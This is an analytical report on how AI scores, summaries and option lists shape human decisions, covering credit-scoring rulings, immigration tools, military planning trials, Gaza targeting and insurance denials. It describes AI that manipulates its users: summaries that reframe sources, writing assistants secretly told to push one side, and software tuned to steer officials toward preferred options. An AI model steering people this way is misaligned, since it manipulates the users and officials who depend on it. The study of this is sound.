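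Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, doubt the ruling's factual premise. In their experience as privacy lawyers, agencies' contracts typically require lenders to consider factors other than the score. They expect the judgment to be hard to apply and warn against extending it to every AI tool that contributes to a decision. They are right that the ruling covers only heavily weighted scores. But a clause requiring lenders to consider other factors is poor evidence that they do, and the Wiesbaden court's finding was about what happened to loan applications.

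The legal status of a credit score also depends on how the buyer uses it. As Verfassungsblog points out, the same score could be a decision at a bank that relies on it alone, but not at a bank that treats it as one factor among several. Yet the credit agency must give people some information before it processes their data, when it may not know which kind of bank will buy the score. Landlords, employers and insurers use credit scores too. One solution would be to treat every credit agency score as a decision. American law already requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers, along with the main factors that lowered them, whatever the scores are used for.

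Courts have since extended the ruling beyond credit. Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to software that the public employment service had developed to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. A lower court had found that there was no automated decision because human counsellors had the final say. The Supreme Administrative Court set aside the lower court's ruling because the estimate could itself be a decision if counsellors relied on it heavily enough. The lower court therefore had to find out how they used it.

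In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It also held that an agency claiming trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The Court suggested that the agency might explain how different personal data would have changed the result. This would show an applicant what affects her score, but she would still need the bank's figures to learn how much the score contributes to a refusal.

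### Immigration files in Canada and Britain

Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to process applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. Chinook runs in Microsoft Excel and copies applicants' details from the department's main case system into a spreadsheet, so an officer can view many applications as rows instead of opening each one across several slow screens. It can also display risk indicators and generate standard wording for refusal notes.

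The department defends Chinook by saying that it contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. By its account, the tool only changes how information appears, and an officer still assesses every application. Even without AI, a tool that changes how information appears can affect the decision. For example, a spreadsheet cell can hold an applicant's bank balance but not her uncle's three-page letter explaining a large recent deposit. An officer who works mainly from the spreadsheet may refuse her because of the deposit without reading the letter. The department can fairly reply that the officer is free to open the letter, and whether officers do so depends as much on their workload as on the software.

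A challenge on these grounds failed in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), in which the Federal Court upheld the refusal of a work permit. Justice Henry Brown accepted that software had helped assemble the input, and called it artificial intelligence. But he held that an officer had made the decision, and that the court's task was to judge whether it was reasonable, regardless of whether AI was used. This standard protects applicants from refusals that make no sense on the record, but it does little for someone who was reasonably refused and would have been approved, just as reasonably, if the officer had seen the file laid out differently.

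A separate Canadian triage system does use data analytics. It sorts visitor visa applications and can find the most routine applicants eligible without an officer's assessment, though an officer still checks whether there are grounds to keep them out of the country. The department does not allow the system to refuse anyone or recommend refusal. This division of work is sensible because a mistaken approval does not harm the applicant. But the effect in the thousand-file example remains, because the sorting still determines whose papers an officer examines for reasons to refuse.

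The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool uses personal data to recommend which people officials should pursue for immigration enforcement and what action to take. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests and publicised them in 2024. According to the documents, officials must write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one.

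The Home Office defends IPIC on the grounds that it follows fixed rules, saves time by prioritising work, and leaves a human responsible for each decision. Requiring officials to give written reasons when they reject the tool's recommendations can also show the department where the tool goes wrong, and it makes it harder for an official to do someone a favour.

But the rule also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day, doubts six of them, and needs ten minutes to write each explanation. Acting on her doubts would add an hour of work to her day, which she can avoid by accepting all 60. The records will also contain no reasons for the recommendations she accepted, which are the cases where she may not have used her own judgment. Requiring a short reason for acceptances as well, or for a random sample of them, would reduce both problems.

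### Summaries that change the reader's mind

A summary can be accurate and still settle a case by what it leaves out. A summary of a loan file might mention "two late payments in 2024" but omit that the applicant was in hospital both times. An officer who reads it could easily refuse a loan she would have granted had she known. She can't notice the omission without opening the file, which the summary was supposed to spare her from doing.

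Experiments suggest that AI summaries can substantially shift readers' choices. For *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa and colleagues asked 70 people whether they would buy various products. Some read customers' original reviews and others read summaries by a language model. Readers of the reviews said they would buy about 52 per cent of the time, and readers of the summaries about 84 per cent. The researchers also found that models changed the framing of the source text in more than a fifth of the cases examined.

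This was a small study of shopping, and people choosing a headlamp have less reason to read carefully than officials with legal duties. The direction of the error may also differ between subjects. The mechanism still carries over, because the products were the same and only their description changed.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The models often turned a cautious finding about the patients in one trial into a general claim that a treatment works. Their summaries were nearly five times as likely as those by human experts to contain such broad generalisations, and asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem. The study did not measure what doctors did after reading the summaries, and companies have since replaced the models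 with much stronger ones. Still, a health insurer's reviewer who sees only "the treatment is effective in adults" cannot tell whether the trial excluded patients like the one whose claim she is reviewing.

An organisation can also measure how much the choice of summary changes outcomes by giving matched officers different but accurate summaries of the same closed files. It should record how often the officers open the underlying documents, because a summary influences officers much less when they check it.

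### What a president sees before a nuclear decision

The same gap between the choice and its inputs appears in the US Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, which the committee approved in June 2026. The draft would bar the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It omits a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill eight days earlier. The committee approved the draft by 18 votes to nine, with Gillibrand voting against it, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (S. 4784)* records.

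Neither provision is law. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's text with the committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include strong limits on military AI in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. Lawmakers were still weighing additions to the bill in early December (The Washington Sun, 2026, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) caution in *The NDAA* that the final rules on autonomous weapons may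 differ substantially from both chambers' drafts.

Under the committee's wording, a president would have to make the launch decision, but she would base it on information from other people and machines. She would learn from early-warning systems whether an attack was under way, how many missiles were coming, where they had come from and how long she had. She could also learn from targeting systems where an enemy's mobile launchers were and how many civilians a strike would kill. She might have only minutes and no means of checking any of it. She might order a strike if told it would kill 20,000 people but not if told it would kill 200,000.

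In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show changing numbers of incoming Soviet missiles that did not exist. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack and stood the crews down. They could do this because they still had access to the sensor data behind the displays. If AI merged all the sensor data into a single assessment, officers could make the same check only if they kept separate access to the original readings and had enough practice to interpret them.

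The way a system expresses its confidence could matter as much as the alert itself. A warning system that detects every real attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000 might be described by its makers as 99.99 per cent reliable. But if the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, false alarms are about a hundred times more common than real attacks, and an alert means the probability of an attack is only about 1 per cent. In a severe crisis, the chance before the alert might be one in a thousand, and the same alert would mean a probability of about 91 per cent. A president who saw "99.99 per cent" on the screen would be somewhat misled in the crisis and badly misled on an ordinary day.

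AI could also improve nuclear warning by catching a false alarm that a tired crew would miss, or by identifying a real launch sooner and giving the president more time to think. A complete ban on AI in warning systems would give up those benefits.

Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or to carry out a launch. The Secretary of Defense could designate AI systems with other uses connected to nuclear command and control as high-consequence. Such a system would need approval from a very senior official, realistic testing, fallback procedures and an identified human decision-maker. The bill would require that person to have the information needed to understand significant outputs, but only "to the extent technically feasible".

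Even the targeting ban would leave room for dispute, because the bill separately allows AI to support analysis, prioritisation and recommendations. Suppose software finds 300 possible targets and ranks them, and an officer approves the top 40. The department could argue that the officer selected the targets and the software only prioritised them. But if a different ranking would have produced a different 40, the software had most of the real authority over which targets were approved.

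An existing policy, the Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, covers the inputs more directly. In it, the department promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to warning and targeting. But an analyst who forwards an AI assessment she has no time to check still counts as a human in the loop, so the promise's value depends on how well she can question the assessment.

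## AI systems that draw up the options

A list of options determines what an official can do about a case, whereas scores and summaries only describe it to her. Political scientists use the term "agenda control" for the power to decide which options others may choose from. Human staff have always had some of this power, since ministers and generals seldom draft their own plans. The loan officer's software limited her options in the same way, because her screen had no button for a smaller loan.

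### The setter model

The standard account of agenda control comes from local referendums on public spending. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes an agenda setter, the only body that may propose a budget. Voters can only approve or reject the proposal. If they reject it, a fallback set in advance by law applies, such as last year's budget or no budget. The setter wants to spend as much as possible.

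The same reasoning applies to a single chooser. Suppose a benefits officer must decide how much to deduct each month from the payments of a man whom her agency overpaid by €2,400. She thinks €50 is right, and she likes a figure less the further it is from €50. If she rejects the software's proposal, the deduction stays at €20. She will accept anything from €20 to €80, because nothing in that range is further from €50 than €20 is. Software tuned to recover as much as possible proposes €80, and she accepts it.

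| Deduction if she rejects the proposal | Proposals she accepts | What the software obtains |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €0 to €100 | €100 |
| €20 | €20 to €80 | €80 |
| €40 | €40 to €60 | €60 |
| €50 | €50 only | €50 |

The officer has the same veto and preferences in every row. Only her fallback changes, and the worse it is for her, the more control the software has over the outcome. If she prefers x and the fallback is a lower figure q, the software can obtain 2x − q.

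The third row implies, surprisingly, that she can be better off if the software can deduct some money without her approval. If it needs her approval for every euro, the fallback is €0 and she ends up at €100. If the rules let it deduct €40 without asking her, she ends up at €60, much closer to what she wanted. Romer and Rosenthal found that most voters may likewise be better off if the setter can impose some tax without their approval, because rejecting a proposal then no longer leaves them with nothing.

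Their other examples follow the same pattern. A highway department that wants to replace a bridge can win approval for a more expensive bridge if the old one is in worse condition, although the best size by cost-benefit analysis would be the same either way. They also warned that making Congress renew programmes from a budget of zero every few years could strengthen the agencies, because overloaded committees would approve generous proposals to keep essential services from lapsing.

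These results rest on the strong assumptions that the setter makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, knows exactly what the chooser will accept, and has no competitor. In *The Setter Model*, Rosenthal (2012) acknowledged that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process.

An officer is protected when the software's designers are unsure what she prefers. Suppose they think she is equally likely to prefer €40 or €50, and the fallback is €20. A proposal of €80 would succeed only half the time and yield €50 on average, while a proposal of €60 would succeed every time, so €60 is the better choice for the designers. But software that logs thousands of accepted and rejected proposals can learn roughly where an officer's limit lies.

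The right to amend usually protects the officer more. If she can simply type in another figure, she will choose the €50 she prefers, but working out a figure she can defend takes effort. If she dislikes that effort as much as being €10 away from her preferred figure, she will accept a proposal of €60 but not one of €70. The more effort her own plan would take, the further a proposal can be from her preference before she changes it, and that effort grows if she loses the skill of planning. Some people do use their power to refuse, as users of AI coding tools reject whole plans more often than single actions.

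A longer list of options does not help by itself. If the software offers €80, €90 and €100, the officer picks €80, and the file records that she chose among three options. If she asks for more, a system with the same target may offer €80 again in different words. Options from a colleague, or from a second system with a different target, would add the competition that the model leaves out.

Further rounds of proposals may not help a committee. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agenda setter who can make one proposal after another gets her favourite outcome whatever the original fallback, provided there are enough possible policies to choose from, because she can win each vote with a different majority. A single officer is safer because she can refuse any step that leaves her worse off than the one before.

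### How a list can tilt a choice

In practice the officer would probably see three or four plans with a few lines about each. How the software compiles that list can affect her choice even if she is free to choose something else.

The simplest way to bias a list of options is to leave one out. The agency may be allowed to waive a debt that arose from its own mistake, but an officer in a hurry is unlikely to think of a waiver if the list contains only repayment plans. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 307 moral dilemmas with two options each and added a compromise and an alternative that changed the terms of the conflict. About 60 per cent of human choices went to the added options, so showing people only the original pairs would have ruled out most of the choices they made. The added options were much less popular in one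 group of dilemmas about safety, so the effect depends on the subject.

A weak option can make the one next to it look better. A deduction of €80 a month seems lenient beside "repay the full €2,400 within 30 days", even if no officer picks full repayment. Marketing researchers call such an option a decoy. The effect is clear in simple laboratory choices but harder to reproduce in realistic ones.

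The evidence on ordering is mixed. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), people chose films, books or podcasts from lists of 150, and the order did not significantly affect how distinctive or varied their choices were. Order may matter more when software compiles a shortlist. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that language models became worse at picking the best candidate as the number of candidates grew, and that they favoured those listed early. If a model picks three debt-advice services from an alphabetical list of 200, the officer may never see a good one whose name begins with W. Splitting the list into smaller groups and repeating the comparison in different orders made the models more reliable but took more computation.

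Defaults work mainly by making other choices take more effort. If the form opens with €80 already filled in, the officer can keep that figure with one click, while changing it takes a new calculation and perhaps a written reason. In the setter model, this extra effort means the software's proposal can be further from what she wants and still be accepted.

The wording of risks can change a choice without changing any facts. For example, "nine in ten people complete this plan" and "one in ten people fall behind on this plan" describe the same record. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension saving in Korea, can isolate the effect of such wording. Participants divide their savings among eleven products, see a portfolio recommended by a GPT model, and may then revise their choices. Some see only the recommended numbers, while others also see a paragraph explaining why certain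 products get little or no weight, so any systematic difference between the two groups comes from the explanation.

This bias can arise without anyone intending it. If an agency judges its software by the money recovered per case, high deductions will rise to the top of the list and waivers will drop off it. A model trained on old files will seldom suggest a waiver if earlier officers seldom granted one.

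### Experiments with suggestions and advice

Writing assistants offer good evidence on AI-written suggestions because they propose the next words and let the writer accept, change or ignore them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone, and the other two had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model, with hidden instructions to argue for one side.

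People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. Convenience explains only part of the effect, since participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post were affected. Most users thought the suggestions were balanced, including more than half of those who disagreed with them.

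The researchers deliberately chose a strong slant to find out what was possible, and the change in people's attitudes was small by the usual statistical standards. The researchers also noted that a language model can be slanted by accident.

Later experiments found a similar effect on more divisive subjects, including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested 2,582 people and found that participants' attitudes moved towards the AI writing assistant's position (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, *Science Advances*, March 2026).

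*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, based on logs of 1,291 writing sessions and interviews with 19 people who were shown replays of their own sessions. Suggestions typically interrupted writers before they had worked out their own ideas. Writers then asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggestion, rather than what they thought, and added their own examples to the suggested idea. Some who disagreed wrote counterarguments, so the assistant had still set the topic. In the logs, topics that the assistant had suggested were more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that writers had accepted directly. Writers felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they had no say over which ideas the assistant suggested.

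Writers with an AI assistant covered a narrower range of topics than those without one. They took about 31 per cent of their text from the assistant but saved only about 7.5 per cent of their time, partly because they had to read and judge its suggestions. An official who evaluates a list of plans drawn up by software may likewise save less time than expected, and may spend her remaining time on the software's ideas instead of her own.

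A November 2026 experiment on charitable giving found no such influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and were told that the winner's decision would be carried out. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they chose to give.

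The advisers' lack of agenda control may be part of the reason, since participants could name any split they liked. It cannot be the whole explanation, because writers could also write anything they liked. People may also have firmer views about their own money than about social media, and the writing assistants had instructions to push one side.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has tested AI-written options in simulated combat. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) is a series of short exercises in Las Vegas. Software teams build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and the Air Force compares crews that use the tools with crews that don't. Breaking Defense reported that in the first exercise, in spring 2025, the tools made decisions about seven times faster and tripled the number of valid solutions.

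The second exercise, held that summer, involved matching weapons to targets. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human crews took 16 minutes to produce three. The software was about 400 times as fast per plan, but not all of its plans would have worked. Claude gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, reports that the software's accuracy was on par with the crews'. It also reports that one tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent.

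AI tools can produce more options than a crew has time to review. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A crew that spent one minute on each would need five hours for a single problem. Someone has to cut the 300 down to a handful, and if software does it, whoever designs the ranking has much of the control over which options the crew considers. If 70 per cent of the options were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be unworkable, and the crew would have little time to find out which.

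*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third exercise, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to draw up plans, 48 per cent of which were viable. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable.

The test was hard for the humans. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. The crews had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, while the company behind the best tool had carefully converted all of it into a form its software could use. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating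 plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that units can carry out.

In the setter model, the crew's fallback is the plan it would write itself. A crew that rejects the software's plan must spend another 19 minutes writing its own, which has about an even chance of working. The crew would therefore be sensible to accept a workable plan, even one it likes much less than the plan it would have written with more time. On familiar problems, where crews plan faster and better, the software would have less power to get such a plan accepted.

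In more recent trials, software has handled more of the process. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, which identified what was out there, matched it with available forces and wrote the plans. One battle manager said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the time one used to take. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said he wanted computers to prepare the best "menu of decisions" for the commander, as a good staff officer does. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) reports that the service was still testing plan-writing tools in July.

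An AI system that draws up options is like a staff officer in that both leave some out. But a general can ask an officer which plans he discarded and why, and another officer would probably have discarded different ones. If every headquarters uses the same AI system, they may all miss the same option.

### Widening and steering

AI can also show people good options they would have missed. The third DASH exercise is a strong example, since a stressed crew is better off with a viable plan than without one. In the study by Choi and colleagues, people chose options written by GPT-5 about as often as options written by humans (62 and 60 per cent). Evaluators generally preferred the models' alternatives, though these tended to be less practical. Designers can aim to broaden what people consider. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles language models play in human decisions, describes systems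 that point out neglected considerations and others that argue against the majority's choice.

Widening and steering both change what people choose, so a change in their choices cannot distinguish the two. A better test is to keep the cases the same and change who or what writes the options. Suppose benefits officers deduct €50 on average when working alone, €75 with software tuned to recover money, and €35 with software tuned to prevent hardship. The €40 gap between the two systems comes mostly from their different targets, which is steering. If both systems instead led officers to grant more waivers, and the officers stood by those waivers after seeing every available option, that would be good evidence of widening.

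The variety of people's choices can also help show whether AI is widening their options or steering them. If AI widens the options, different people should find different ones that suit them, whereas steering tends to make their choices more alike. The narrower essays in *Reactive Writers* look more like steering. So do the choices in *The Basic B*** Effect*, where AI agents choosing on people's behalf made less distinctive and less varied selections than the people themselves. But convergence is a bad sign only where people have good reason to differ, because good advice will lead everyone to the same plan if that plan is clearly the best.

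It also helps to record what people would do before they see the AI's answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI system's answer. When it differed from theirs, they switched about 33 per cent of the time. The researchers could measure this because they had recorded the first answers. An official's first draft would provide the same baseline and give her something to fall back on.

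Software that evaluates options needs testing as well. In the study by Choi and colleagues, language models chose the added options 41 per cent of the time when humans had written them and 82 per cent when GPT-5 had, while people showed almost no such difference. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an agency that used one model to write plans and another to shortlist them could discard human proposals that its officers would have chosen.

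The Air Force could run these tests within the DASH series. Each crew would write down a rough plan before seeing the software's, and matched crews would then work on the same problem with tools from different companies. The speed and viability figures show that the best software can produce workable plans quickly, but comparing the crews' final choices would show how much they depend on which company's software drew up the options.

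## Human approval that becomes routine

Most of these rules still require a person to approve a decision, however much software has contributed to it. That approval is a check only if the reviewer would notice a bad recommendation and refuse it. Reviewers may miss a bad recommendation because they have too many cases, because they stopped looking after seeing hundreds of sound ones, or because they trust the software more than the case file. If they do notice, they may approve it anyway, because their superiors are more likely to blame them for wrongly rejecting a recommendation than for wrongly accepting one.

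### Time per case

A reviewer who works seven hours without a pause has 25,200 seconds to divide among her cases.

| Cases per day | Time for each | What she could do in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10.5 minutes | Read the main documents and check a doubtful figure |
| 400 | 63 seconds | Read a short summary |
| 1,260 | 20 seconds | Look at one or two fields on a screen |
| 21,000 | 1.2 seconds | Click |

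An organisation can move her from the top row to the bottom row without changing any rule, by sending her more cases. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and she receives 400 cases a day. She can check 42 of them in seven hours and has to approve the other 358 with little or no checking. If the software is wrong in 20 of the 400 cases and she picks the 42 at random, she will find about two of the errors. Checking every case would take ten people, and the organisation may well have bought the software to avoid employing that many.

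AI agents carry out tasks in many small steps and can request approval faster than any clerk could. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the management term "span of control", meaning the number of workers one manager can handle. They argue that somebody needs to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They expect the number to vary with the task, since sensitive work justifies closer and more expensive oversight.

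### Habit and misplaced trust

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may stop looking if she rarely finds anything. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered images for a particular kind of object. They missed about 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

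Better software can therefore make reviewers worse at catching errors. Suppose a program errs in 5 per cent of cases and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of those errors, so 2 per cent of all cases go wrong. A new version errs in only 1 per cent of cases, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees a mistake, catches only 20 per cent of them. The overall result is clearly better, with 0.8 per cent of cases going wrong, but the reviewer now prevents one error in every 500 cases, down from 15.

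*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar drift, based on a literature review and interviews with 14 experts. As agents prove useful, operators read their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. This is expert judgement, and the paper gives no measured rate for the drift.

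Automation bias can affect even an attentive reviewer. Human Rights Watch (2024) attributes it partly to a belief that machines are more neutral than people. Experiments have found it in some settings but not in others, and its size varies a good deal.

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged about 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others. All 44 had taken a course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. A stronger model would not have removed the effect, because the researchers planted the errors, but in practice it would give doctors fewer wrong answers to follow.

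Rosbach and colleagues found a smaller effect in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025). They asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but the specialists abandoned a correct first estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them larger, so a lighter caseload would presumably not have eliminated them.

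*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and did not find it. Participants were no more likely to follow advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because the last experiment took place after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefits fraud. Because the test compared algorithmic advice with human advice, someone who follows every recommendation would also show no automation bias, but would still be a poor check.

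### Blame for disagreeing

A reviewer who doubts a recommendation also has to consider the blame she could face for her decision. Let p be her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Let A be the blame she expects if she approves a wrong recommendation, and R the blame she expects if she rejects a right one. If she wants to keep her expected blame as low as possible, she rejects only when pA is greater than (1−p)R, or equivalently when p is greater than R/(A+R).

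A reviewer who expects equal blame for wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting a recommendation will reject any that she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If she expects ten times as much blame for a wrongful rejection, she will reject a recommendation only when she is more than 91 per cent sure that it is wrong, so she will approve some that she thinks are probably wrong. But a wrongful approval may do the people affected ten times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, in which case she should reject a recommendation once the chance that it is wrong exceeds 9 per cent.

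Reviewers often risk more blame for disagreeing with the software than for agreeing with it. A reviewer who agreed can point to the software and to colleagues who would have done the same, but one who disagreed made an individual choice and may have had to justify it in writing, as officials using the Home Office's IPIC tool must. Tomašev and colleagues also discuss "authority gradients", an aviation term for gaps in rank or experience so wide that junior people keep their doubts to themselves. A manager who praises the software and asks for faster approvals could easily have the same effect on a reviewer.

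If a serious error becomes public, the person who signed may be blamed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they had little control over. But that blame is uncertain and may come years later, whereas a manager gets annoyed at a slow reviewer the same day.

### Target approvals in Gaza

The most serious reported case of routine approval concerns Israeli air strikes in Gaza in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the news site Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who described a machine-learning system called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that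 the target was male. The officers also said the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were marked in error. Checking a target's sex could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man with no connection to an armed group. Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war presume that a person is a civilian. A known error rate of one in ten was therefore a strong reason to examine each name more closely.

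The officer who gave the figure of 20 seconds per target handled dozens of targets a day. Even with sixty targets, a seven-hour day would have allowed him seven minutes for each, so caseload does not explain the 20 seconds. According to Common Dreams, an officer said that he and his colleagues checked the system's work at first and later came to rely on it.

Pressure and policy seem to explain more. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, which relays interviews by the Guardian, reports that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser signed it off. The sources said that after 7 October, superiors shouted at them to produce more targets. Abraham reports that the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to find out why the system had marked someone. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*,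 from a British defence think tank, suggests a mixture of automation bias, pressure for quantity and fatigue.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It says it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It describes the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and says it is not a list of people the army may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike. It also denies having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

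Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with Human Rights Watch's findings. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. But the organisation could not document when and where the army used its tools, or how far the army combined them with other intelligence. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' accounts, and RUSI cautions that nobody can fully verify such reports without access to the system.

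The military's statement about its directives and the officers' statements about their conduct could both be true, because a directive may require an independent examination while the officers bound by it spend 20 seconds on each name. That would be a very clear case of erosion, but proving it would require the military's own records of how long analysts spent on targets and how many they rejected.

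Even by the critics' account, people still made at least one important decision, since officers reportedly set the score above which the system marked someone as a target. Lowering that threshold could add thousands of names at once, while an officer reviewing the names could only remove them one by one.

In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a fiercely critical article in +972 Magazine, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that the laws of war apply to attacks one at a time, so once an army produces targets by the thousand, a human signature on each strike reveals very little about the total harm. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. Daniel's claim that AI made killing on this scale possible is contested and difficult to test, because political leaders were also demanding more strikes. But he is right that individual approval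 is limited, since even a conscientious officer who examines every target never decides whether there have been too many strikes.

### Bulk denials at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna faces a similar accusation about refusing to pay for care. Its software, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flags claims that do not match the company's criteria. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, with an average of 1.2 seconds of medical review per claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. At that rate, reviewing all of them took about 100 hours.

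One of Cigna's medical directors rejected 60,000 claims in a single month, according to the lawsuit described in Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). If she had spent 21 seven-hour days on nothing else, she would have had less than nine seconds for each claim. Unlike the Israeli officer, she could not have reviewed her cases properly. ProPublica and the plaintiffs' law firm concluded that doctors must have been confirming the software's decisions in bulk.

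Cigna called the lawsuit "baseless" and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx, according to Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. Cigna has also said that the reviews take place after treatment and therefore affect who pays, not whether patients get care.

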